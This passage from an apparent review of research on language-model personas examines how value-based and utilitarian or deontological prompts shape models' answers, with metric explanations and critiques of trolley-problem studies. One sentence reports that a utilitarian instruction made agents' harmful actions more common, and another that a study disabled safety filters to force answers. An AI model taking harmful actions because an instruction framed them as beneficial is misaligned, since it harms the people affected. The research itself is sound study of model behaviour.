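The second score concerns the links between values and behaviour. One table contains the correlation of each value with each behaviour in people, and another contains the same correlations for the personas. The behaviour score is the correlation between the two tables, taken cell by cell:

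$$S_B = \rho\left(\text{vec}(C^{H}),\ \text{vec}(C^{M})\right)$$

Here *C*ᴴ is the human table, *C*ᴹ is the model's, and "vec" means writing a table out as one long list. Suppose there are two values, benevolence and power, and two behaviours, giving to charity and boasting. With invented numbers, the score works like this:

| Population | Benevolence and giving | Benevolence and boasting | Power and giving | Power and boasting | Score |
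|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 | |
| Personas, effects three times too strong | 0.90 | −0.30 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Personas, effects ten times too weak | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Personas, every number 0.20 too high | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Personas, every number within 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

The human numbers average 0.05 and differ from that average by 0.25, −0.15, −0.25 and 0.15. The exaggerated personas' numbers differ from their own average by exactly three times as much (0.75, −0.45, −0.75 and 0.45). Multiplying the differences by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so the score is perfect. The personas in the last row are the closest to people overall but get the lowest score. The row above gets a perfect score even though its benevolent personas boast more than others and benevolent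 people boast less.

A high behaviour score therefore shows that the effects have the right relative pattern, but not that their size is realistic. A persona governed by one value seems quite likely to exaggerate them.

### How closely the personas matched people

Structure scores ranged from 75 to 88 with the three mixtures based on human proportions. The choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of mixture, which Yehudai and colleagues emphasise. Average scores ranged from 74.5 for GPT-OSS-20B to 86.7 for Mixtral 8x7B, with no clear relation to model size. The realistic mixture gave no advantage over the uniform one for behaviour.

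The behaviour scores varied much more from one test to another:

| Test | What the persona answers | Human comparison | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity game | Whether to keep 15 shekels, or have a partner and a charity receive 15 each | 46 Israeli students | 77.7 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often it did each of 85 things in the past year | Samples from four countries | 72.5 |
| Big Five | 60 statements about its personality | 246 Israeli students | 64.4 |
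| Donations | How likely it is to give to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 45.2 |
| Prosocialness | How often it helps, shares and comforts | 585 young Italians | 39.1 |

Only the charity game requires a decision, and the persona has no money to lose. The other tests are self-reports, and a persona has no past year of behaviour to report. The everyday-behaviour questionnaire also groups actions by the value they express, so a persona built to value power only has to claim to do what power-seeking people do. The best score comes from the test with the weakest human benchmark, a sample of 46 students in which each correlation has a standard error of about 0.15.

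A human-like value structure doesn't guarantee human-like links between values and behaviour. Mixtral had the best structure score and the second-worst behaviour score (51.5), while GPT-OSS-20B had the worst structure score and the third-best behaviour score (63.8). Self-reports are also an imperfect guide to choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation between the two of only about 0.3 in models and 0.4 in people.

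### When the prompt does not name the value

Yehudai and colleagues also tried replacing the value's name and definition in the prompt with a Portrait Values Questionnaire filled in by a model given a value prompt. The average behaviour score was 59.0 when the prompt named the value and 41.5 when it contained only the questionnaire.

This comparison is a good test of whether models rely on surface cues. Every completed questionnaire contains the same 40 descriptions, and only the ratings differ, so a model can't tell a power persona from a benevolence persona by vocabulary alone and has to infer the priorities from the ratings. The average gap of 17.5 points suggests that models rely heavily on the named value and its definition, but the results are split between models.

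| Model | Value named | Questionnaire only |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 61.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.9 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.1 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6 | 67.6 |

The pattern nearly disappeared in three models and barely changed in the other four. Qwen3's result is odd, since it is the largest of the seven and had the best behaviour scores in the main experiment. Its score with the value named is also lower here than its average of 68.0 in that experiment, so something specific to this comparison may have affected it.

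For the last four models, this is fairly strong evidence that value personas don't depend on echoing a label. It is weaker evidence of a motivational structure, since a model given a high rating for "being rich is important" might keep the money only because that choice is closely related to the statement.

Prompts that named a value without defining it also worked less well, producing the expected oppositions between groups of values less consistently in the yes-or-no test. A likely reason is that a word like "universalism" doesn't convey its technical meaning in Schwartz's theory.

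### Personas that reject a value

If Schwartz's circle describes how a model fills in a persona, a persona that rejects a value should resemble people who hold the values opposite it. Hyland, Newsham and Prince tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*. For each of the ten values, they wrote one persona that held it and one that did not, and gave each persona a 57-item version of the questionnaire 300 times.

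The personas mostly answered as Schwartz's theory predicts. Those that did not value stimulation or self-direction answered much like those that valued conformity, tradition or security. Those that did not value benevolence or universalism resembled the persona that valued power. The prompts' wording can't easily explain all of this. Each prompt included three descriptive words, some found by an automated search for related terms. The persona that did not value stimulation was "characterised by trait, fright, deed", and only "fright" suggests a cautious traditionalist.

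Other personas did not work as intended. The prompt described the persona that rejected achievement as "incapable" and "stupid", and that persona gave nearly every item the lowest rating. The persona that rejected security still scored above the human median on personal security, and the one that valued security did not exceed the median on societal security. The hedonist's description included "moral philosophy" and "ethical motive", which are close to the opposite of what Schwartz means by hedonism, yet its hedonism score rose.

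In the Lancaster study, the way the questionnaire was presented also affected the results. When GPT-4o-mini received all 57 items at once, 16 of the 19 narrower value scales were internally consistent, meaning that items about the same value received similar answers within a run. When it received the items one at a time, none were. Hyland and colleagues take this to mean that the model needs surrounding context to answer coherently. A simpler explanation is that all the runs used the same prompt. With separate prompts, nothing connects the answers in a run, so random variation in one answer can't carry over to the next. In a single long reply, the earlier ratings are part of the model's input, so later ones can be consistent with them. Serapio-García and colleagues also asked Big Five items separately, but they gave the model many different personas, so there were real differences for the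 scales to measure.

Hyland and colleagues interpret their results as simulation under particular prompts and not as evidence of stable motives.

### Setting the strength of a value

Real profiles contain many values of different strengths. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to answer 500 open-ended prompts as someone who strongly rejects, slightly rejects, slightly values or strongly values a given item. The 32 items were values, rights, duties and moral concerns from four theories, including Schwartz's.

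A judge model scored each answer by ranking it alongside five reference texts that expressed the value to a known degree. The researchers chose ranking because when different models rated the same text directly, they disagreed 48% of the time about whether it supported or opposed a value. Ranking cut the disagreement to 29%, which is still high.

Models differed a lot in how much their expressed values shifted. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted little, especially when instructed to reject benevolence or universalism, while Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted strongly in both directions. Among the values, conformity hardly moved, hedonism went up but not down, and security mostly went down because models already expressed it strongly. A population simulated with these personas would have too few people who don't care about pleasure, however carefully the prompts specified them.

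When a persona combined two values, similar ones added up roughly as expected, while opposed ones competed. With five values at once, the one marked "strongly values" dominated. When a persona was told to value universalism strongly and conformity slightly, its expression of conformity could fall below the model's default, whereas simply echoing the prompt would have raised it. A motivational structure should produce this kind of trade-off, but the evidence here comes from written answers that another model judged, and conformity was hard to raise in the first place.

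Kim and colleagues also used value profiles to predict how American demographic groups answer survey questions. Compared with a prompt that gave only the group's name, the profiles raised accuracy from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and by two or three points for two other models. The researchers built the profiles from 5% of the survey data, so some of the gain may come simply from having seen some of the group's answers.

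### Values in conflict

A forced choice between values reveals more than a rating of each. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote three scenarios for each of 12 pairs of values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. In one, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. They varied the scenarios to produce 1,440 questions for ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed a value.

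Models argued for surveillance when playing a security official and against it when playing a civil-rights activist, with their neutral answer in between. This ordering held for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. It shows that models can play a role, but the prompt had told them which side to argue for. Two models were also told to let a single value govern all their decisions. The chosen value then ranked first in all 20 cases, even where it had ranked last before. Few people put one principle above all others, so this result is better evidence that models follow instructions than that they portray people realistically.

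The models' default priorities depended on the setting. Compared with their questionnaire answers, all ten gave more weight to benevolence and tradition in concrete conflicts, while nine gave less to power and conformity. When the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice, all ten gave more weight to security and less to hedonism. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the pressure test with personas, so it is unclear whether a pleasure-seeking persona would stay in character when it had to decide quickly.

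They also found that models could favour a value in a decision without speaking well of it. The models remained very slightly critical of power and conformity, on average, even when asked to praise them, and favourable towards self-direction and universalism even when asked to criticise them. If this carries over to personas, a simulated executive might seek power while sounding faintly embarrassed about it, unlike many people who want power.

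### Values that swing and values that stay put

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes models that change their answers unpredictably ("swing") yet resist attempts to correct them ("rigidity"). Its demonstration of swing is not very convincing as evidence about values, because the task was to guess which emoji belongs to a tweet. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to over half the questions.

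The survey evidence is better. *Do LLMs Have Values?* put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models in 625 contexts, converted the answers to Schwartz's ten values, and compared the results with those of about 95,000 people. The more advanced models formed tight clusters at the edge of the human range or beyond it. Most models differed more from the country most similar to them than the two most different countries differed from each other. The paper therefore warns against using models as substitutes for people in research.

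This warning is about models without personas, but it also applies to the best mixture in the study by Yehudai and colleagues, where a model without a value prompt made up 53% of the population. The mixture could score well because the structure score ignores averages, so a population can reproduce the human map of values even when most of its members hold opinions that few people share.

To assess how rigid each value was, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used tests on two small models to predict the least intensive method that would shift it: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning or full retraining. On new data, 14 of the 20 predictions were correct. A prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, all except tradition in both models and security in one, so predicting "a prompt" every time would have been more accurate.

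Other studies found different values hard to change. Kim and colleagues had trouble with conformity, while security was the difficult value in the Lancaster personas. How hard a value is to change seems to depend heavily on the model and the method of measurement, so anyone building value personas has to check each value in the model they plan to use.

### What the circle adds

The main argument for Schwartz's theory is that it predicts trade-offs between values, which the Big Five do not. Researchers can use his circle, which places conflicting values opposite each other, to predict values that the persona prompt leaves out and to choose dilemmas in a principled way.

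Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use it for both purposes. Their aim is to give users advice that fits their values. They sampled pairs of values from different parts of the circle to create 1,501 dilemmas, and took 152 varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. For each question, a model first judges how relevant each of 19 values is. If *u* is a value's importance to the user, relative to that user's average, and *r* is its relevance (0, 0.5 or 1), the value's score is

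$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v$$

The two values with the highest scores go into the prompt, along with a note about relevant values that matter little to the user. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to travel. Stimulation is fully relevant and important to her (0.9), so it scores 0.9. Security is equally relevant, but she cares less about it than about most things (−0.4), so the prompt includes a note to give it low priority. Tradition matters most to her (1.5), but it is irrelevant here, so it scores 0.

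This method matched users' values better than a prompt with the complete profile, even though the complete profile contained everything in the shorter prompt. A model that treated the profile as a set of motives should have been able to pick out the relevant ones itself. The result suggests that models make poor use of long profiles, so adding more detail may not make a persona more realistic.

Models have probably processed many descriptions of Schwartz's theory, which may also explain why their questionnaire answers fit his circle of values. They could reproduce the oppositions in the theory without reproducing the answers of people who don't fit them, such as those who rank both benevolence and power high.

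### A value system made for models

Some researchers doubt that human values are the right categories for models. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, applied the lexical approach behind the Big Five to text written by models. They extracted the values expressed in the text, measured them in 33 models with 21 value prompts each, and reduced them to five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

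The new system fitted the models' answers better than Schwartz's on one common index, scoring 0.68 against 0.56 for his four broad groups and 0.23 for his ten values. A perfect fit is 1 and statisticians usually want at least 0.90, so none of them fitted well. On another common index, the new system did slightly worse than Schwartz's. It predicted which of two models was safer with 87% accuracy, against 81% and 74% for the two versions of Schwartz's system, but the margins of error were 9 to 16 points.

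The comparison of fit also gave the new system an advantage, because Ye, Zhang and colleagues derived its five factors from half of their measurements and tested them on the other half, but used an automated measure of word similarity to sort the same terms into Schwartz's categories. The five factors form a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following, much as openness to change lies opposite conservation in Schwartz's. The objection to Schwartz's particular values therefore does little to undermine the idea that some values oppose each other.

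As with the Big Five, personas that represent people still need human categories, but a model may translate those into its own. The rule-following factor combines order and prudence with efficiency and timeliness. If a model treats "tradition" as a form of rule-following, it may portray a devout villager as unusually punctual.

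## What does a utilitarian or deontological persona change?

A utilitarian prompt makes a model more likely to choose intervention in trolley problems and similar dilemmas. A deontological prompt adds the language of duty to its answers but changes its decisions little. Both effects are hard to measure, because rewording a dilemma can change a model's answers more than either persona does.

### How researchers make and score the persona

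The simplest prompt names the theory or sums it up in a slogan, such as "do whatever produces the most good." A longer one lists the theory's rules, such as never harming an innocent person. Some researchers suggest the theory only through the wording of the question, and others train the model on replies that follow the theory. These methods could have quite different effects, because a slogan leaves the model to fill in the rest from its training data about utilitarians, while a rule list contains sentences the model can copy into its explanation.

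Researchers can easily score a persona's choices by counting how often it agrees to the sacrifice, or by having it rate the act's acceptability from 1 to 7. Its reasons are harder to score. *Where Paths Split* (2026) notes that even human annotators struggle to put a number on how deontological a free-text answer is. It therefore measures the probability the model gives to "deontological" or "utilitarian" as its next word. This produces a clear score, but a surface cue would be enough to change which label gets the higher probability.

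*MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning itself. For 1,000 realistic cases, 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote roughly 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, each weighted from −3 to +3. A language model checks which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. A separate set of 150 cases tests reasoning within five moral theories. Models favoured two of them, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's deontology.

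### Twenty-seven trolley problems

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of ethical prompts in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, giving 14 models from six companies 27 variants of the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. Other variants replace the one person with the Mona Lisa or the decision-maker's life savings.

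Ding and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it was an ethics expert, guided by one of nine outlooks or by none, and that it had to answer yes or no and explain why. They collected 378 answers for each outlook and flagged any answer that conflicted with its explanation, such as a "yes" followed by an argument against pulling the lever.

| Outlook in the prompt | Agreed to intervene | Answer and explanation conflict |
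|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness | 67% | 6% |
| None | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

The utilitarian prompt raised the rate of intervention by 16 percentage points, while the deontological prompt lowered it by three, or about 11 of 378 answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, found a similar imbalance when agents chose actions. A utilitarian instruction made harmful actions much more common, while a deontological instruction made them only slightly less common.

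The instruction to obey the law cut intervention to 37%, so models can hold back when a prompt gives them a reason to. "Deontology" may be a vaguer instruction than "obey the law", because deontologists disagree about which rules exist and how strict they are.

The rate of intervention is also a poor measure of how utilitarian answers are, although Ding and colleagues sometimes use it that way. No duty obviously requires a deontologist to let five people die to save a painting. Many deontologists would even pull the lever in the original case, because the one person's death is a side effect of saving the five, not the means. Some of the answers in the 63% are therefore ones a well-informed deontological persona should give. Virtue ethics, a theory about character, also looks almost identical to utilitarianism by this measure.

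Ding and colleagues also compared the personas' answers with millions of public votes on the same dilemmas. The utilitarian personas agreed least with the public, and the fairness personas agreed most. That matters if the personas are meant to represent the general public, but a utilitarian persona should resemble utilitarians, and the votes don't show which voters were utilitarians.

### Reciting a rule and deciding by outcomes

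The 14% conflict rate is better evidence of a problem because it measures how often the persona's answer conflicts with its own reasons. About 53 of the 378 deontological answers had this conflict, compared with 19 of the utilitarian ones. Ding and colleagues observe that the deontological rules often forbid harming innocents, but that the models switched to deciding by consequences in high-stakes cases.

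The answer format may help to explain how this happens. It put the yes or no before the explanation, so a model that does not reason beforehand has to answer before writing any reasons. That answer draws on everything the model has learned about trolley problems, including that pulling the lever is the popular choice (73% of the public votes in the original case). The explanation comes afterwards and can easily draw on the prompt's list of duties, even if those duties don't support the answer. A utilitarian persona is less prone to this mismatch, because the popular answer and the count of lives usually favour the same choice.

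Some apparent conflicts could reflect a more moderate theory, in which a duty can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. But a persona that holds this view should mention the exception. If it writes that harming innocents is never permissible and still pulls the lever, it has not applied its stated rule. Even when the answer and explanation agree, the stated rule may not have produced the decision, since a model can choose first and then find a reason that fits.

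Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested directly whether the order matters. They used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, and gave the models no ethical persona. A second model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were deontological, such as protecting the vulnerable, and eight were consequentialist, meaning that they appeal to outcomes, as utilitarians do. The score was

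$$\text{gap} = p_{\text{consequentialist}} - p_{\text{deontological}}$$

where each *p* is that theory's share of the reasons. The average gap was 0.05 when the models reasoned before deciding and 0.23 when they explained a decision they had already made. In other words, consequentialist reasons made up about 53% of the total before the decision and 62% after it. Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before a decision as mostly deontological, but their average shows a nearly even mixture.

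When models reasoned before deciding, they gave more deontological reasons but made choices that look more utilitarian. If the groups differed in size, models that reasoned first saved the larger one 79% of the time, compared with 64% when they decided first.

Part of the explanation is that the categories don't correspond neatly to choices. Samway and colleagues classify the idea that all lives have equal value as deontological, yet models that used it more also tended to save more people. This makes sense, because someone who thinks every life counts equally has a good reason to save five people instead of one. A classifier that looks for the language of equality or duty can therefore label a simple count of lives as deontological.

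### Refusals that look like principles

To measure what a persona changes, researchers need to know how the model answers without one. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, was much more utilitarian than the older GPT-4o. Himmelreich repeated their test in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), using four OpenAI models and several wordings. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?" One variant described the situation in full, and another asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Himmelreich also reworded the footbridge dilemma, which involves pushing a bystander. The table shows the percentage of answers in favour of the sacrifice, out of 100 for each wording.

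| Model | Dilemma | Original wording | Described in full | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Trolley | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | Footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Trolley | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Footbridge | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini | Trolley | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | Footbridge | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 | Trolley | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| o3 | Footbridge | 5 | 43 | 9 |

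GPT-4o's 14% may not reflect a deontological leaning, because 69% of its answers to the original trolley prompt were refusals or gave no clear verdict. Himmelreich attributes these to safety training, which makes the model wary of a user who seems to be asking for advice about killing someone. The apparent leaning disappeared when the wording changed. In the footbridge case, GPT-4o answered with a plain "no" at least 97% of the time under every wording. Pulling the lever but refusing to push anyone is close to what many deontologists would recommend, so a model's trolley answers alone don't make it a utilitarian.

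The wordings are not quite equivalent, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. This difference might explain part of GPT-4o-mini's jump from 7% to 92% on the footbridge. It can't explain the change in GPT-4o's trolley answers when the prompt described the situation in full, because that version still asked what the user should do. GPT-4o-mini's answers are also suspect because it kept saying "yes" to the trolley problem even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

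Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. Answers may also vary when the prompt is identical. GPT-4o agreed to pull the lever in 30% of Himmelreich's first set of trials and 14% nine days later, although OpenAI's interface reported the same model version.

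Studies also differ in how they handle refusals. Ding and colleagues told the models they must answer and turned off safety filters where they could. Samway and colleagues repeated the question up to ten times if a model refused or used the wrong format. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a standard follow-up message to ask the model to choose one of the options. These methods produce more complete data, but a model's answer under pressure may differ from the one it would have given freely. It is safer to report refusals as a separate category, as Himmelreich does.

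The model's answers without a persona also limit how much a persona can change them. If a model already pulls the lever every time, a utilitarian prompt can't raise the rate, and a deontological prompt can't lower GPT-4o's rate of zero on the footbridge. Ding and colleagues' average of 66% without a theory left room in both directions. The utilitarian prompt raised it by 16 of a possible 34 points, and the deontological prompt lowered it by only 3 of a possible 66. A fair test would run every wording with and without the persona and compare the differences.

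### What happens in a group

A model's leaning can also shift during a conversation. Keshmirian and colleagues had two or three copies of the same model discuss dilemmas for six rounds, and compared their ratings with those of a single copy. In personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, all six models rated the sacrifice as more acceptable in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Overall, the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

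Most of the groups became more accepting of harming people without becoming more impartial, so it is misleading to call this shift simply "more utilitarian". On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, acceptance of instrumental harm rose significantly in five of the six models. Keshmirian and colleagues also report an overall rise in impartial beneficence, or equal concern for strangers, but their results for individual models show significant falls in three and no significant rise in any.

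None of these models had an ethical persona. Still, anyone who simulates a committee should expect its members to drift during the discussion, and should compare a deontological committee with one that has no assigned theory rather than with a single model.

### Keeping to one principle

A persona should also apply its theory consistently across questions. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested this with three small open models and reported that up to 78% of replies conflicted. The 78% figure came from a scenario in which a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child comforts her by saying he is at the grocery store.

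The three deontological prompts each described the situation in terms of duties and asked, "Is this morally correct?" None of the prompts named a theory. Nokhiz and colleagues then translated the replies into formal logic, with help from Google's Gemini, and checked pairs of them for contradictions. The 78% is seven of the nine pairs for this one scenario. Across all four scenarios, the contradiction rate was 25% for deontology. The paper gives 22% for utilitarianism, though its results for the separate scenarios imply 19%.

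These numbers probably overstate the inconsistency. One version of the question described the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, while another described telling the truth as a failure to protect a vulnerable person, so the two appealed to different duties and asked about opposite acts. Llama, one of the models, replied to both that the matter was complex and that a comforting lie could be compassionate. Nokhiz and colleagues still counted a conflict because one reply based the verdict on motives and consequences and the other on weighing honesty against harm, which most readers would call a difference of emphasis.

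The study raises a difficulty for deontological personas. Duties can conflict, and if a prompt lists them without ranking them, two opposite answers may both be faithful to the list.

### Training a model on a theory

A model trained to follow an ethical theory can be tested without mentioning the theory in the prompt, which removes the prompt as a source of surface cues. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) started with 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and chose one of two actions each time. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with rewards for choosing the action Claude had chosen under a given theory and for reasoning in the style of that theory. They tested it on new dilemmas with no ethical theory in the prompt.

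The model's score for the chosen theory rose by 0.757 after utilitarian training and by 0.450 after deontological training. These are not percentages of decisions. If *s*ᶠ is how closely the model's choices match theory *f*, from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\tilde{s}^f = \frac{e^{s^f/\tau}}{\sum_{f'} e^{s^{f'}/\tau}}$$

which compares the match with theory *f* to the matches with all three theories. The constant τ determines how much a difference counts. Suppose a model matches utilitarianism in 70% of its choices and each of the other theories in 60%. With τ at 1, its utilitarian score is 0.36, and with τ at 0.05 it is 0.79. With τ at 1, no change in behaviour could raise a score by more than 0.42, so An and Du must have used a smaller value, which magnifies differences.

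The direction of the result is still good evidence that the training carried over to new cases. However, the model learned Claude's version of each theory, and the labels may contain Claude's mistakes. The smaller gain for deontology doesn't necessarily mean deontology is harder to teach, since a model that already made many deontological choices would have had less to gain.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested whether an ethical theory learned on a narrow topic spreads to a model's general beliefs. They trained copies of a small model on replies to harmful requests, such as one asking the best time of day to rob a shop, after another model had revised the replies to fit a written set of consequentialist or deontological principles. The consequentialist copies then endorsed utilitarian statements more than deontological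 ones, and the deontological copies did the reverse. This happened even when the harmful requests all came from a single category, such as harassment, though the effect was less sharp for the consequentialist copies.

The statements were about following moral rules and weighing consequences, so a copy might endorse them because it had learned the vocabulary of its training replies. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test the copies on dilemmas, which would have shown whether the beliefs affected their choices.

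### What an ethical theory adds to a persona

An ethical theory is most useful where duties and outcomes conflict. Suppose the manager has promised an employee that his job is safe, but could save two other jobs by dismissing him, then eight, then eighty. A utilitarian persona should dismiss him as soon as the total benefit outweighs the harm. A strict deontologist should never dismiss him, and the prompt can specify how many jobs would justify it for a moderate one. Neither the Big Five nor Schwartz's values make such a precise prediction.

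Researchers can also check whether the persona gives the right kind of reason, whatever it decides. In a test of *MoReBench*'s criteria, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same cases. The two sets had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria appear to measure the reasoning rather than the verdict. Researchers can therefore mark down a deontological persona that keeps the promise only because breaking it would be bad for morale.

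However, neither theory predicts much about how the manager runs a meeting or answers her email. Even on moral questions, the theories often lead to the same answer. Del Pinal and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between their consequentialist and deontological models when both were trained on a broad range of harmful requests, presumably because both theories provide good reasons not to help with a robbery.

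Utilitarianism and deontology apply more widely than trolley problems suggest, but that doesn't mean they describe most of a person's behaviour. Everyday life is full of small moral choices, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked, which is one of the cases in *MoReBench*. Utilitarianism in principle applies to every act, since every act has consequences. But its answer about the meal depends on how much the friend would mind, and the model has to invent that.

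Another problem is that the two labels combine attitudes that don't always occur together, as in the groups that accepted more harm without becoming more impartial. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), a competing-target experiment, reports that internal directions for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning can replace one another. *Where Paths Split* defends using only two theories because they often conflict, which gives researchers a clear signal, but it accepts that adding more would be valuable. This defence is reasonable for an experiment but less convincing for a persona, because few people are pure utilitarians or pure deontologists.

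It is better to specify each attitude separately. A prompt could describe someone who cares about strangers as much as friends but would not harm one person to save others. The questionnaire that Keshmirian and colleagues used for consequences, norms and inaction can help check the result. It separately varies whether acting would have better consequences and whether it would break a norm. A persona that refuses to act even when acting is beneficial and permitted probably prefers inaction, whatever it says about its principles.

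Finally, sacrificial dilemmas are the standard test even for personas built on other frameworks, such as the virtual executives of Garzon-Vico and colleagues, and the famous ones are common in models' training data. A model may give the utilitarian answer to the footbridge dilemma, which is to push the man, without being able to apply utilitarianism to anything else. New cases help, and *MoReBench* is keeping half of its cases private for this reason. But a new story with the same structure may still trigger the textbook answer.

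A more revealing test would change a fact so that the textbook answer is wrong. If the man on the footbridge is too light to stop the trolley, pushing him would kill him and save nobody. A utilitarian should refuse, but a model that merely associates "utilitarian" with pushing would probably push him anyway.

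## Which framework works best when they are tested on the same task?

No framework works best overall. In the closest thing to a direct comparison, the Big Five and Schwartz's values predicted people's opinions equally well, and neither did better than explanations written without any theory. Using a theory did help with film ratings, but which one helped most depended on the model. No study seems to have tested all three on the same personas yet.

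### The same people, explained in different terms

Joshi and colleagues compared theories using PB&J ("Psychology of Behavior and Judgments"), a method in which a model explains a person's known answers and then predicts their other answers. They kept the person's demographic details and known answers the same and changed the theory behind the explanations.

One respondent, a divorced, very conservative Protestant woman over 65, said that her family put no pressure on her to marry her partner. GPT-4's Big Five explanation was that her conscientiousness had taught her self-reliance and her extraversion had helped her explain her decisions to her family. Its explanation using Schwartz's values cited self-direction and achievement, on the grounds that her high income and success had given her the confidence to choose for herself.

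GPT-4 made up both reasons from details about her that were already in the prompt, so any gain in accuracy must come from the model making better use of those details.

Joshi and colleagues tested the personas on 750 people from American opinion surveys and 100 users of the film-rating site MovieLens, with ten questions or films for each person. A film prediction counted as correct only if it matched the person's exact rating on a scale of 1 to 5. Besides the two theories, they tried reasons based on life experiences and on primal world beliefs, a theory about whether people see the world as safe, enticing and alive with purpose. They did not test utilitarian or deontological reasons. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

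| What the persona contains | Opinions, GPT-4 | Opinions, Mistral 7B | Films, GPT-4 | Films, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 45.7 | 33.0 | 35.3 | 22.9 |
| Demographics and known answers | 49.6 | 42.2 | 34.8 | 21.2 |
| The same, with free-form reasons | 53.7 | 47.0 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| With life experiences | 54.1 | 47.6 | 30.5 | 22.4 |
| With the Big Five | 53.6 | 46.1 | 35.8 | 29.3 |
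| With Schwartz's values | 53.5 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 26.7 |
| With primal world beliefs | 54.4 | 45.5 | 38.0 | 30.5 |

The choice of theory hardly mattered for opinions. With GPT-4, the Big Five and Schwartz's values differed by about ten answers out of 7,500. Using a theory at all made little difference either, since free-form reasons did as well with GPT-4 and slightly better with Mistral.

The theory mattered more for films. With GPT-4, free-form reasons made predictions ten points worse than giving no reasons, while Schwartz's values made them five points better. The Big Five gained half a point over the best persona without reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

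Whether values or traits predicted film tastes better depended on the model. With Mistral, the Big Five was 2.6 points more accurate. Averaged over Mistral and GPT-4, the frameworks' accuracies differ by less than a point. The ranking also changed with the model on a second measure, which is how far the predicted ratings would have to move to match the overall pattern of the real ones. With GPT-4, this distance was 0.61 stars for Schwartz's values and 0.84 for the Big Five, but with Mistral it was 1.14 and 0.64.

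Joshi and colleagues tested each version against the best persona without reasons, but did not test the theories against each other. Their results imply a standard error of somewhat under two points for a difference on the film task, so the 4.1-point advantage of Schwartz's values with GPT-4 is a little over two standard errors. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the comparison had been chosen in advance, because a reader could pick out any of several pairs after seeing the results.

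Accuracy also varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. This looks as if some people were far more predictable than others, but most of it comes from asking only ten questions. If every person's answers were equally predictable, at 54%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{10}} \approx 0.16$$

or 16 points. PB&J therefore can't tell us much about whether traits suit some people and values suit others.

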